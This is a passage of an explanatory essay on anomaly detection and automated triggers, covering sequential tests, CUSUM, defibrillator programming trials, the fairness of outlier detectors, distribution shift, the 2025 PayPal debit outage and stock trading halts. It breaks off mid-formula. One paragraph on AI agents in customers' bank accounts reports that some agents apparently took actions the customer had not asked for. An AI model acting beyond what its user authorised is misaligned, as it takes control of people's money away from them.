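So far the bank has decided on the evidence it has, but it could also wait for more. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis ran into the problem of when to stop gathering evidence as wartime analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, this led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. Wald set out the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

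Wald's test tracks how many times more likely the observations are if the suspicion is true than if it is false. This ratio starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it. The test stops with an accusation if the ratio reaches an upper limit or an acquittal if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues to the next observation. For a 1% chance of accusing an innocent person and a 10% chance of missing a guilty one, the limits are about 90 and 0.1.

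Suppose new devices make up half the logins to a hijacked account and a tenth of the logins to an honest customer's. Each new-device login multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5, and each familiar one multiplies it by 5/9. Three new-device logins raise the ratio from 1 to 125, past the upper limit, while four familiar ones lower it to just below 0.1 and clear the account. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

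The probability that an account has been hijacked also depends on the base rate. If 1 account in 1,000 is hijacked, a ratio of 125 gives a probability of only 11%. A fourth new-device login raises it to 38%, enough for the £100 hold, and a fifth to 76%, just enough for the £1,500 freeze. These figures assume each login is independent evidence. A customer who has bought a new phone will use it every time, so her fifth login adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

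Most accounts are used honestly at first, and the bank wants to know when that changes. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is designed to detect such changes. Bourazas (2026) explains the steps in the lecture course *Statistical Process Control*. CUSUM takes each reading's distance above normal in standard deviations, subtracts a small allowance (usually 0.5), and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it is reset to zero. If it passes a limit, CUSUM raises an alert.

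The woman in Lyon spends an average of €200 a week, with a standard deviation of €40. If she, or someone with her card, starts spending €260 a week, a detector that flags only weeks outside €122 to €278 may never raise an alert. Each of those weeks is 1.5 standard deviations above normal, so it adds 1 to the running total, which passes its limit of 5 in the sixth week and triggers an alert.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares the average number of readings before an alert under CUSUM and under a rule that flags any single reading more than three standard deviations from normal.

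| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Single-reading rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| No change (every alert is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small changes much sooner than a Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alerts, but it is slightly slower to detect a large jump, so factories often run both.

With every such method, reducing false alerts means detecting changes later, but a small added delay can make false alerts much rarer. In Bourazas's tables, raising the CUSUM limit from 2.85 to 5.07 increases the average time between false alerts from 100 readings to 1,000. By an approximation in the same lecture, the delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation then grows from about 6 readings to about 10.5. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the general pattern, in which delay grows in proportion to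 the logarithm of the time between false alerts. Making false alerts ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed number of readings to the delay, here between four and five, whatever the starting point.

Human behaviour will rarely offer conditions this favourable. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) notes that the proof that CUSUM is the best method assumes the patterns before and after the change are both known exactly, and calls that assumption extremely oversimplified in practice. The tables also assume independent readings. In Bourazas's example, if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, a chart set up to give a false alert every 200 readings gives one every 38. Human behaviour is often correlated in this way, since someone on holiday today will probably be on holiday tomorrow.

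### The case for speed

Collecting four more readings may take a second or a month. If a thief can empty an account in two minutes, an alert in the sixth week comes too late. Acting at once is right when the harm would occur before the next useful evidence arrives, the harm could not be undone, and a mistaken action would do little damage. A short hold suits these cases because it keeps the money in place while the bank looks for more evidence. The decision is hard when both the harm and the action would be quick and severe.

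An implanted heart defibrillator monitors the heartbeat of a patient at risk of sudden death. When it detects a dangerously fast rhythm, it treats the heart without human approval, using either a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. Its trigger has a heart-rate threshold and a waiting time, which is how long the fast rhythm must last before the device acts.

The case for a defibrillator with a low threshold and a short wait looks very strong. In ventricular fibrillation the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes without treatment. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (Thøgersen et al., 2017) reviewed ten patients whose normally functioning defibrillators did not treat fibrillation in time, and five of them died. If a wrong shock cost the equivalent of £1,000 and a death £2 million, the break-even probability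 of fibrillation would be 0.05%, and the device should shock at almost any sign of it.

### MADIT-RIT

MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial that Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested when an implanted defibrillator should treat a fast heart rhythm. It assigned 1,500 patients, who had defibrillators as a precaution, to one of three device settings and followed them for 1.4 years on average. A treatment counted as wrong if the device gave it for a fast rhythm that did not come from the heart's main chambers, such as one caused by exercise.

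| | Conventional | Higher threshold | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device treats at (beats per minute) | 170, after 2.5 seconds; 200, after 1 second | 200, after 2.5 seconds | 170, after 60 seconds; 200, after 12 seconds; 250, after 2.5 seconds |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Patients with a wrong treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients whose first wrong treatment was a shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
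| Patients with a correct treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths from any cause | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Patients with the higher threshold were 55% less likely to die than those with conventional settings, a difference that chance would produce about one time in a hundred (p = 0.01). Patients with the longer delay were 44% less likely to die, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.06). The mortality results are based on 71 deaths in total, and the trial's main aim was to reduce wrong treatments. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the mortality result hypothesis-generating. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial.

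Later work has supported its main lesson. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes a further analysis of the MADIT-RIT data, in which many arrhythmias stopped on their own during the longer wait. Those that persisted were still treated, and neither fainting nor deaths increased. In another trial, ADVANCE III, a longer detection time cut treatments by 37%, again without compromising safety.

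The break-even calculation used the wrong inputs. It should use the probability that the patient will die without treatment, and a correctly detected arrhythmia is much weaker evidence that the patient will die than doctors had assumed. The calculation probably also underestimated the harm of treatment. Most of the treatments that the new settings avoided were painless pacing, which the American College of Cardiology suggested may also harm these patients.

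Both mistakes are easy to make about people. A correct alert about an odd login or a heated message may concern something that would have come to nothing, and the operator of a trigger may never see how a freeze affects the person. For defibrillators, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic said doctors should favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", as Candace Stuart quotes him in *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*. He accepted that this means missing some important arrhythmias. The same rule would suit many other triggers.

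Those misses are hard to count. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review from Barts Heart Centre in London, reports that an internal check of 849 patients found no missed arrhythmias, yet staff later came across six patients who had died without the shocks they needed. Doctors seldom read a defibrillator's memory after a death, and studies of how well the devices detect arrhythmias mostly use episodes that patients survived. This is the selective-labels problem, which MADIT-RIT largely avoids by counting every death in each group, regardless of the cause or what the device recorded. An equivalent trial of account freezes would randomly assign customers to different thresholds and add up all their losses from both fraud and freezes.

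Asking the patient first also works in some cardiac cases. A wearable defibrillator sounds a warning before it fires, and a patient who is still conscious can press a button to stop the shock. De Sensi and colleagues report that in one registry of 781 patients, 22 stopped 47 impending shocks this way. About half of those episodes were real, sustained arrhythmias that the patients were evidently tolerating. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes a similar confirmation through a phone app for implanted devices.

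A customer's answer is weaker evidence than a patient's, since a thief holding the phone can also press the button. Thieves can also learn how long a bank waits and finish sooner, whereas an arrhythmia does not adapt to the settings. Doctors had chosen these patients for their high risk, and a real arrhythmia set off the device in more than a fifth of those on conventional settings, a far higher rate than the 1 in 1,000 card payments that are fraudulent. When a defibrillator fires, a cardiologist can usually read from its recording what the heart was doing, while a bank may never learn why a customer behaved oddly. A patient with a defibrillator has agreed to the device and bears the consequences of both kinds of error, the needless shock and the missed arrhythmia, whereas an honest customer whose account is frozen is harmed by a mistake made largely to protect the bank and other people.

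## Who decides what counts as normal?

Doctors broadly agree on what a healthy heart rhythm looks like. No comparable standard exists for how people should spend money, travel or use a computer, so someone has to choose the baseline. People who fit it badly get more than their share of false alerts.

### Three baselines

When the woman in Lyon orders her €900 camera, the bank can compare the order with the payments of all its customers, with those of a peer group, or with her own past payments. The results can differ, because a €900 order is large for most customers but routine for professional photographers, and it may be her first that large.

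The choice of baseline can determine whether a person counts as overweight. Ian Hacking recounts in *Kinds of People* (2006) that in 1903 two American insurance associations defined "overweight" as weighing more than the average insured person of the same age, height and sex. By that peer baseline, roughly half of insured people are overweight, however heavy or thin they are as a group. In 1998 the World Health Organization and many national bodies instead adopted a single cut-off, a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) above 25.

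Software vendors often supply the whole-population baseline, because they see data from many clients. They may also set the threshold, as Stripe does for shops that keep its default settings. The operator, such as a bank, usually chooses the peer groups, and a public body can set one threshold for everyone. Even when the baseline is a customer's own past behaviour, the bank chooses which habits to track, how far back to look and how big a departure matters. All three baselines also depend on whoever decided what data to record, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. Missing travel records, for example, have made residents look like emigrants to a benefits agency.

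Each baseline has a weakness. A whole-population baseline mostly describes the majority. A peer-group baseline requires someone to define the peers, and it can miss misconduct that the peers share. For example, members of a fraud ring look normal when compared with one another.

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) show that two detectors can treat the same people differently. They simulated two groups of 1,000, with the same share of wrongdoers in each, and then deleted members of one group at random. Isolation forest, which flags cases that are easy to separate from the whole dataset, began to flag too many honest members of the shrunken group. Local outlier factor, which compares each case with its nearest neighbours, flagged fewer members of that group, because wrongdoers who resembled one another no longer stood out from their neighbours. Since the total number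 of alerts was fixed, the larger group received more of the false alerts.

A personal baseline avoids comparing people with strangers, but it misses anyone who has been cheating from the start, and it works badly for new customers. Suppose a bank flags any week in which spending is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the customer's own average, which should flag 5% of ordinary weeks. If the bank estimates the average and standard deviation from only four weeks of history, it will flag about 18% of ordinary weeks. With a year of history, it will flag about 6%.

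The bank can widen the limits for new customers, which makes theft harder to detect, or use a baseline from similar customers. But it knows little about a new customer beyond age, address and perhaps nationality. It therefore judges a recent immigrant or an 18-year-old mainly as a member of a group until it has enough history to judge the individual.

### Common and proper

In *The Normal and the Pathological*, the philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem (2008) distinguishes two meanings of "normal". The word can describe a statistical fact, such as the average of a trait in a species, or an ideal against which to judge individuals. An anomaly detector measures only the first. But the two meanings are hard to keep apart in practice, and an employee who reads that a customer's behaviour is "abnormal" may well think something is wrong with it.

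Experiments suggest that most people's idea of "normal" mixes what is average with what is ideal. Cowles and Knobe, in *The Average Isn't Normal*, describe a study in which one group estimated the average amount of television people watch in a day, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount. The "normal" figure fell between the other two. The same pattern appeared for many other quantities, including weekly exercise and the percentage of pupils bullied at a school. As early as 1920, the statistician Karl Pearson regretted that the name "normal curve" led people to believe that every other distribution was somehow abnormal.

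For Canguilhem, an anomaly is in itself only a difference ("The anomal is simply the different"). It becomes a disease only in relation to an environment and a way of living in which it does harm. Canguilhem therefore sides with authors who compare individuals with their own past states rather than with a statistical mean. This gives some support to personal baselines, but Canguilhem also describes health as the capacity to live by several norms and to establish new ones after a crisis. By analogy, a customer who emigrates or changes career departs sharply from her own past, and this may be a sign that things are going well.

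Setting a norm can also change the people it describes. Hacking counts the creation of norms among the "engines" that the human sciences use to discover facts about people and that also make up new kinds of people. In what Hacking calls the looping effect, people respond to being classified, and their response alters the classification. When psychiatrists in the 1970s began to diagnose multiple personality, patients typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. Hacking does not discuss banks, but a category such as "high-risk customer" could work in a similar way if people whose cards keep failing switch to cash and so look even more unusual.

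*Governing others* (Aradau and Blanke, 2017) examines anomaly detection by intelligence and security agencies, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, declassified papers and the British government's case for its surveillance powers. Aradau and Blanke argue that these agencies now treat the outsider as an anomaly rather than as an enemy or a dangerous deviant. The anomaly may be a dot apart from the others, a spike in activity over time, or a node in an odd position in a network. They regard this as a change in how security works, and their later book, *Algorithmic Reason*, extends the analysis to the making of "dangerous others". If they are right, it is harder for suspects to defend themselves, because being flagged as an anomaly involves no specific accusation, such as belonging to a banned group, that they could deny.

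### From "unusual" to "suspect"

The reasoning that leads from an unusual payment to a suspected customer has four premises:

1. Her behaviour really is unusual.
2. The baseline describes how people like her behave when they are honest.
3. Unusual behaviour is dishonest more often than ordinary behaviour is.
4. The difference is large enough to justify treating her as a suspect.

The best case for the first premise is that payment records are exact and software measures every customer the same way, which a suspicious shopkeeper might not. But errors in the data can be worse for some groups than for others. When Ding and colleagues made one group's measurements noisier and scattered the wrongdoers widely, all four detectors they tested wrongly flagged more of that group's honest members and caught fewer of its wrongdoers. Some records are also skewed in one direction. Ding and colleagues cite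 arrest counts, which overstate offending by African Americans because of racial disparities in arrests.

Defenders of the second premise can correctly say that no baseline fits everyone and that one learned from millions of people fits most of them, but this doesn't help the people whom the baseline fits badly.

The third premise is strong when a different person is behind the behaviour, such as a thief who uses a stolen card without knowing the owner's habits. Davidson and Ravi's *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (2020) quotes a standard definition by the statistician Hawkins, in which an outlier deviates so much as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". A thief is a different mechanism, but so is a new job, a divorce or a newborn baby. The premise is much weaker for benefit fraud or tax evasion, because the same person fills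 in the forms whether honestly or not, and a careful cheat will try to look ordinary. Only a record of how past cases turned out can show whether the premise holds in a particular setting.

The fourth premise depends on what "treating her as a suspect" involves. One in twelve of the alerts from the bank's first detector is correct, which is enough to justify a text message but not nearly enough to justify a police report. Better precision only partly answers the moral objection that the bank is acting on her resemblance to other people, when she may have done nothing identifiably wrong.

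### How a neutral threshold falls on a minority

A detector can fail on the second premise even if nobody intends it and the data contain no errors. Suppose that 95% of a bank's 100,000 customers belong to a majority and 5% to a minority, and that the detector scores them on one feature, such as how late at night they shop. The feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but its mean is 0 in the majority and 2 in the minority. The feature has nothing to do with fraud, which is equally common in both groups.

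The bank sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of the majority. Members of the minority cross it if they are 0.33 above their own group's average, and about 37% do. The detector flags about 940 of the 95,000 people in the majority and 1,850 of the 5,000 in the minority. Members of the minority are flagged about 37 times as often as members of the majority and account for two thirds of all alerts.

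Raising the threshold makes this imbalance worse. If the bank raises it to about 2.95 to cut the share of customers flagged from 2.8% to 1%, the minority's share of the alerts rises to 85%, because the higher threshold flags 84% fewer people in the majority but only 54% fewer in the minority.

A feature that does reveal fraud is more realistic. Suppose 1% of each group are fraudsters, and fraud adds 3 to a person's score in either group. The last column of the table shows what happens if the bank gives the minority its own threshold of 4.33, which is 2.33 above the minority's average.

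| | Majority, threshold 2.33 | Minority, threshold 2.33 | Minority, threshold 4.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged | 931 of 94,050 | 1,835 of 4,950 | 49 of 4,950 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 711 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Precision | 43% | 3% | 43% |

The separate threshold misses 13 more fraudsters but spares nearly 1,800 honest people. Comparing each customer with her own past would have much the same effect if she had enough history, and the bank would not need to know her group.

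### What the fairness research has found

Researchers began to study this problem seriously only around 2020. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) point out that outlier detectors flag statistical minorities, and that social minorities are statistical minorities too. In their simulation, the smaller group's outlier scores rose as it became smaller relative to the other group. Removing race or sex from the data does not solve the problem, because features such as postcode can stand in for them.

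One remedy is to judge people against their own group, as with the threshold of 4.33. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) adapts local outlier factor and reports large gains in fairness for a small loss in detection quality. Shekhar and colleagues object that the method needs to know each person's group when it makes the decision, which is unlawful in several important settings.

Their own detector, FairOD, uses group membership only in training. It learns to compress and rebuild each record, and uses the rebuilding error as the anomaly score. An ordinary detector of this type rebuilds records from rare groups badly because they contribute little to its training. FairOD adds a penalty when scores correlate with group membership, and another when it changes the ordinary detector's ranking of people within each group. Without the second penalty, a detector could equalise its flag rates by flagging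 people at random.

Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, which covered incomes, credit, tweets and online advertisements. In each, the larger group was four times the size of the smaller, and 5% of cases were outliers. FairOD detected outliers about as well as the ordinary detector and flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates, a ninefold improvement. The outliers in these datasets are only stand-ins for wrongdoing. In the income data, for example, they are people who earn more than $50,000.

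In simulations by Ding and colleagues, FairOD performed well when one group was much smaller, but it wrongly flagged more of the disadvantaged group when some members misreported their group and altered other details to match. People who fear discrimination have a reason to do this. None of the four detectors performed best against every kind of bias.

Whether a detector looks fair also depends on how fairness is measured. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) modifies a detector to treat people under and over 25 more equally on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. Its measure of fairness is whether the area under the ROC curve is the same for both age groups. In the bank example, that area is about 0.98 for both groups, because fraudsters stand out equally well from the honest members of their own group. The single threshold of 2.33 would therefore look perfectly fair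 by this measure.

A detector can also be fair to each group separately but unfair to combinations of groups. Davidson and Ravi's 2020 paper gives an example with eight people, of whom a detector flags four. Half of those flagged are women and half are married, as in the whole set. But the detector has flagged every married man and every unmarried woman, and nobody else. Davidson and Ravi devised a search for such combinations, but here, too, a human expert has to set the limits for what counts as unfair. One such limit is the American "80% rule", under which a detector that flags four men should flag no more than five women.

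In *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs* (2025), the same two researchers audited a fairness-enhanced detector that Davidson had helped to design. They ran it on 50,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 attributes. The detector was fair to each attribute individually. But compared with the ordinary version, it raised the rate of unfair treatment from 39% to 48% for combinations of two attributes and from 49% to 64% for combinations of three. Forty attributes allow more than a trillion combinations, so no designer can add a correction for each. Some of the attributes, such as eyeglasses, matter little to anyone's rights, and the result comes from one detector and one dataset. Still, it means that a vendor's assurance that a product is fair by sex and by race is weak evidence that it treats older Black women fairly, for example.

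Many operators don't record sex, race or religion. For such cases, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) presents a tool that sorts people into clusters by how differently the algorithm treats them, then checks on separate data whether the differences could be due to chance. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) also works without group labels. It presents a way to find the split of a dataset with the largest gap in reconstruction error, then uses that split in a method that reduces the gap. Both can find a badly treated cluster that nobody thought to look for, but a person still has to work out who is in it and whether the difference in treatment is justified.

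### Should flag rates be equal?

Equal flag rates would be a mistake if the groups really differ in how often they do what the detector looks for. Suppose 1% of the majority (950 people) and 4% of the minority (200 people) commit fraud. A perfect detector flags those 1,150 people. If it had to flag the same share of each group without raising more alerts, it would flag about 140 innocent people in the majority and miss about 140 fraudsters in the minority. Ding and colleagues accept this objection. They write that groups may differ by nature in their rates of crimes such as money laundering, and that penalising them at different rates could then be appropriate, unlike in hiring or lending.

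One reply is that a real difference in base rates justifies only a proportionate gap in flag rates. Ding and colleagues measure the disproportion by dividing the ratio of the groups' flag rates by the ratio of their base rates. If fraud is four times as common in the minority, but the detector flags its members 37 times as often, the detector exaggerates the difference about ninefold.

The evidence that groups differ in how often they commit fraud often comes from the system whose fairness is in question. If a bank mostly investigates one group, it will mostly find fraud in that group, and a model trained on those findings will send investigators back to it. Shekhar and colleagues prove that when a detector does better than chance and flags equal shares of each group, wrongdoing must be more common among the flagged members of at least one group than in that group as a whole. Flagged cases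 therefore can't show how common wrongdoing is in each group, even when the detector flags groups at equal rates. A bank can estimate those rates by investigating a random sample of customers from each group, regardless of their scores.

Ding and colleagues also offer a better standard than equal rates. They define a detector as fair if two people with the same incriminating features have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their group or irrelevant features. A group would then be flagged more often if it launders more money, but not if it shops late at night. Somebody has to decide which features are incriminating, which is easier for a forged document than for an odd pattern of transfers.

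Corrections also leave some people worse off. With the original threshold of 2.33 and a feature unrelated to fraud, equalising the flag rates without changing the number of alerts would move about 1,700 of them from the minority to the majority. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that warns universities about struggling students, uses the records of 42,138 domestic and international students to test whether each fix reduces errors or only changes which students they affect. In the bank's case, spreading useless alerts evenly is fairer than concentrating them on 5% of customers, but it would be better to drop the feature.

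## What happens to the alerts when normal behaviour changes?

When honest customers change their habits and the baseline stays the same, more of their payments set off alerts. Suppose a bank's scores for honest payments follow a bell curve, and the bank sets its threshold three standard deviations above the mean. About 0.13% of honest payments cross it. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is only two standard deviations above it and 2.3% cross, about 17 times as many. The same happens if the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by half, so a bank that checks only the mean could miss the cause.

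### What can change

Statisticians sort distribution shifts by what has changed. In covariate shift, the inputs change, because honest people start to shop, travel or log in differently. In label shift, the base rate changes, for example because the police break up a gang of card thieves. In concept drift, the same signal starts to mean something different. For example, a payment that looks ordinary is weaker evidence of honesty once thieves have learned to imitate their victims.

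The table shows how each change affects a bank with 1,000,000 payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of the fraud at a threshold of three standard deviations.

| | Alerts a day | Correct alerts | Precision | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2,249 | 900 | 40% | 100 |
| Honest scores rise by one standard deviation | 23,627 | 900 | 4% | 100 |
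| Fraud falls to 200 payments a day | 1,530 | 180 | 12% | 20 |
| Thieves imitate their victims, and the detector catches only 18% | 1,529 | 180 | 12% | 820 |

In both of the last two rows, the bank's fraud team would see about a third fewer alerts on the day, with a precision of 12%. The bank can't tell whether most of the thieves have gone or most are getting through until cardholders read their statements and complain, which can take weeks.

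### Spring 2020

Lockdowns changed the inputs to detectors almost everywhere at once in spring 2020. In Britain, shops shut and the online share of retail sales rose from about a fifth in February to about a third in May, according to the Office for National Statistics. Because card fraud is concentrated in remote purchases, a detector will usually treat an online order as riskier than a payment at a till. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest online payments and 0.25% of honest payments in shops. If payments moved online in the same proportion as sales, its overall false positive rate would have risen from 0.6% to about 0.83%. It would have produced nearly 40% more wrong alerts for the same number of honest payments, even though its error rate for each kind of payment had not changed.

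Customers who had never ordered anything online probably fared worse than this average, since an online order also departed from their own history. Other signals became more useful. With few people travelling, a card payment in a distant country was better evidence of theft in April than in January. Banks rarely publish their false positive rates, so the size of the effect on real fraud models is hard to know.

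### The PayPal weekend

A baseline can also go out of date when someone else's system fails. PayPal collects money from German bank accounts by direct debit and normally screens out suspicious debits before they reach the banks. In August 2025 that screening broke down. KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), which does not name the payment company, reports that the filters were down from a Friday evening to Monday morning. Some of the unchecked debits were for several hundred million euros each. If a filter normally stops 98% of bad debits, its failure multiplies the number reaching the banks by 50, even if bank customers' habits haven't changed.

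The banks' own detectors were slow to detect this. KPMG explains that the detectors look for known risk patterns and for unusual amounts or behaviour by individual customers, and nobody had tuned them to spot masses of faulty debits from one large submitter. Many also run in batches on working days, and staff mostly don't review the alerts at weekends. Once the banks understood the problem, they blocked all the company's transactions.

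The usual figure for the blocked payments, more than €10 billion, comes from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which did not specify its sources, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) reports that a banking source gave Reuters a range from hundreds of millions to billions of euros. PayPal spoke only of a temporary interruption affecting "certain transactions", in a statement quoted in the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*.

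The block also stopped legitimate payments. According to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*, PayPal handles almost 30% of German online sales, and staff at one payment processor were still checking payments by hand days later to avoid booking them twice. KPMG cites estimates that the episode affected several hundred thousand customers, including shops that did not receive their money. It credits the block with preventing losses but does not say how many of the blocked payments were legitimate.

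Blocking everything was defensible while the banks could not tell good debits from bad ones, because a delayed direct debit usually does little harm. The rules that KPMG found missing included one for implausibly large retail debits, a simpler safeguard that might have spared most customers. A rule that holds any retail debit above, say, €50,000 needs no learned baseline, and it would have caught the most implausible debits on the Friday night.

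### AI agents in customers' accounts

Banks have long had reason to suspect a login that moves through an account at machine speed, because thieves' software did this and customers rarely did. In October 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that large US banks were finding third-party AI agents inside customer accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. Some agents also appeared to take actions the customer had not asked for. One executive said the bank struggled to tell customer-authorised agents from rogue ones that had got into an account. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

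Suppose a bank sees 2,000 automated logins a month, and thieves make 1,800 of them. An automated login is then 90% likely to be a theft, which is above the 75% break-even for the £1,500 account freeze in the earlier table, so the freeze is justified. If customers' own agents add another 18,000 automated logins a month, the probability falls to 9%, which is too low to justify even a one-day hold on a payment. This happens even though thieves log in as often as before and the software still identifies automated logins perfectly.

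Several banks have responded by blocking or restricting agents. This spares them from telling legitimate agents from malicious ones, but customers lose a service they evidently want. Mills reports that most banks also allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. That could make an automated login with a customer's password suspicious again, because legitimate agents would have their own way in.

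### Learning from its own decisions

Selective labels, the gaps that a system's own actions leave in its records, can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose the bank blocks 50,000 payments a month of one kind, such as large gift-card orders from new customers, because 40% of them used to be fraudulent. At the earlier costs of £500 for a missed fraud and £100 for stopping an honest customer, blocking is right when the chance of fraud is above 17%. If honest demand for gift cards then surges and the true share of fraud falls to 5%, blocking a payment costs £70 more than letting it through. That adds up to £3.5 million a month, and honest customers bear most of it.

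The bank cannot see this in its own records. If its software leaves blocked payments out of the training data, the old 40% estimate stays in place indefinitely. If the software records them as fraud, the next model will learn that such orders are always fraudulent. Complaints help only a little, because thieves can complain too and many honest customers pay another way instead of complaining.

The bank can check what share of blocked payments are still fraudulent by releasing a random 1% of them, which is 500 a month. If the share is still 40%, the bank will see about 200 frauds and lose £100,000, while 300 honest customers will save £100 each, for a net cost of £70,000. If the share has fallen to 5%, it will see only about 25 frauds. The sample pays for itself if it prevents about one month of mistaken blocking in every fifty. A sample of 100 payments would be enough to tell 40% from 5%,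 at a fifth of the cost.

If the bank draws the sample payment by payment, a thief who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment through, so the bank should draw once per card. It may want to exclude very large payments, but then it learns nothing about them.

Random release is suitable only where someone can make up for any loss it causes. It would be unsuitable for a gunman detector, for example, because it could let a real gunman through. In such cases, people can check a random sample of alerts before anyone acts on them, although this delays the response.

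### How one halt led to the next

An automatic action can also change the data that the next trigger uses. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), written for the SEC, the American markets regulator, describes a trigger that US stock exchanges have for each security. The baseline is the average price over the past five minutes, with a band of a fixed percentage on either side. If the quoted prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange halts trading in that security for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction, and the reopening price becomes the next baseline.

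On 24 August 2015, share prices plunged at the opening of trading. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that track an index and trade like shares. Four in five exchange-traded products had no halts, but those that did often had several. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Its breakdown shows that 90 of them halted, though the covering memo says 90 did not. Fifty funds halted more than four times, and one halted 11 times.

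The reopening rules help to explain the repeats. NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of these funds, let the reopening price differ from the last sale by only 5%, 2% or 1%, with the 1% limit applying to securities above $50. The exchange later called these limits too narrow, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015).

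Suppose panic selling pushes a fund worth $100 down to $75 and sets off a halt. The fund can reopen no higher than $75.75, and that becomes the baseline. With a band of 10%, buyers willing to pay $100 can push the price only to $83.33 before the next halt. The fund goes through two more halts on its way back to $100, even though it is moving towards the right price. This case is simplified, but Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows.

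Halts may also have spread from one security to another. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, told the New York Stock Exchange that they had wanted to buy more during the fall. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, list the halts among the reasons they held back. A firm that buys one fund often offsets the risk by selling a related one, which it can't do while the related fund is halted. Between two halts in one fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large companies, the gap between its buying and selling prices reached more than 250 times the average, compared with about six times for two other funds that track the same index.

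That doesn't prove the halts caused the trouble, since thin trading can produce both halts and wide gaps. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the halts to a spike in trading volume and a pullback by those who normally supply offers to trade. Wilson and colleagues, who wrote for the exchange, also credit the halts with slowing the sell-off and protecting investors from bad prices.

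Another safeguard, a 15-minute halt of the whole market, was not triggered because the S&P 500 index never showed the required 7% fall. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the companies it lists in that index. For shares that had not yet opened, the index used the previous Friday's closing prices. It therefore showed a maximum fall of 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell by 7.8%, according to the SEC summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. A halt might not have helped, as that fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

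Exchanges have since changed how they reopen trading in a halted security. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within the limits, the halt lasts another five minutes and the limit widens by 5%, but only on the side under pressure (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, 2016). The SEC also approved a rule that other exchanges must normally wait for the security's home exchange to set the reopening price, which the exchanges expected to reduce repeat halts (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, 2017). The new baseline then comes from a price at which the waiting orders can trade.

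### Drift monitoring and retraining

Drift monitoring compares recent data with data from the time when someone set the baseline. Credit scorers often use the population stability index, which sorts cases into bins and adds up

(a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

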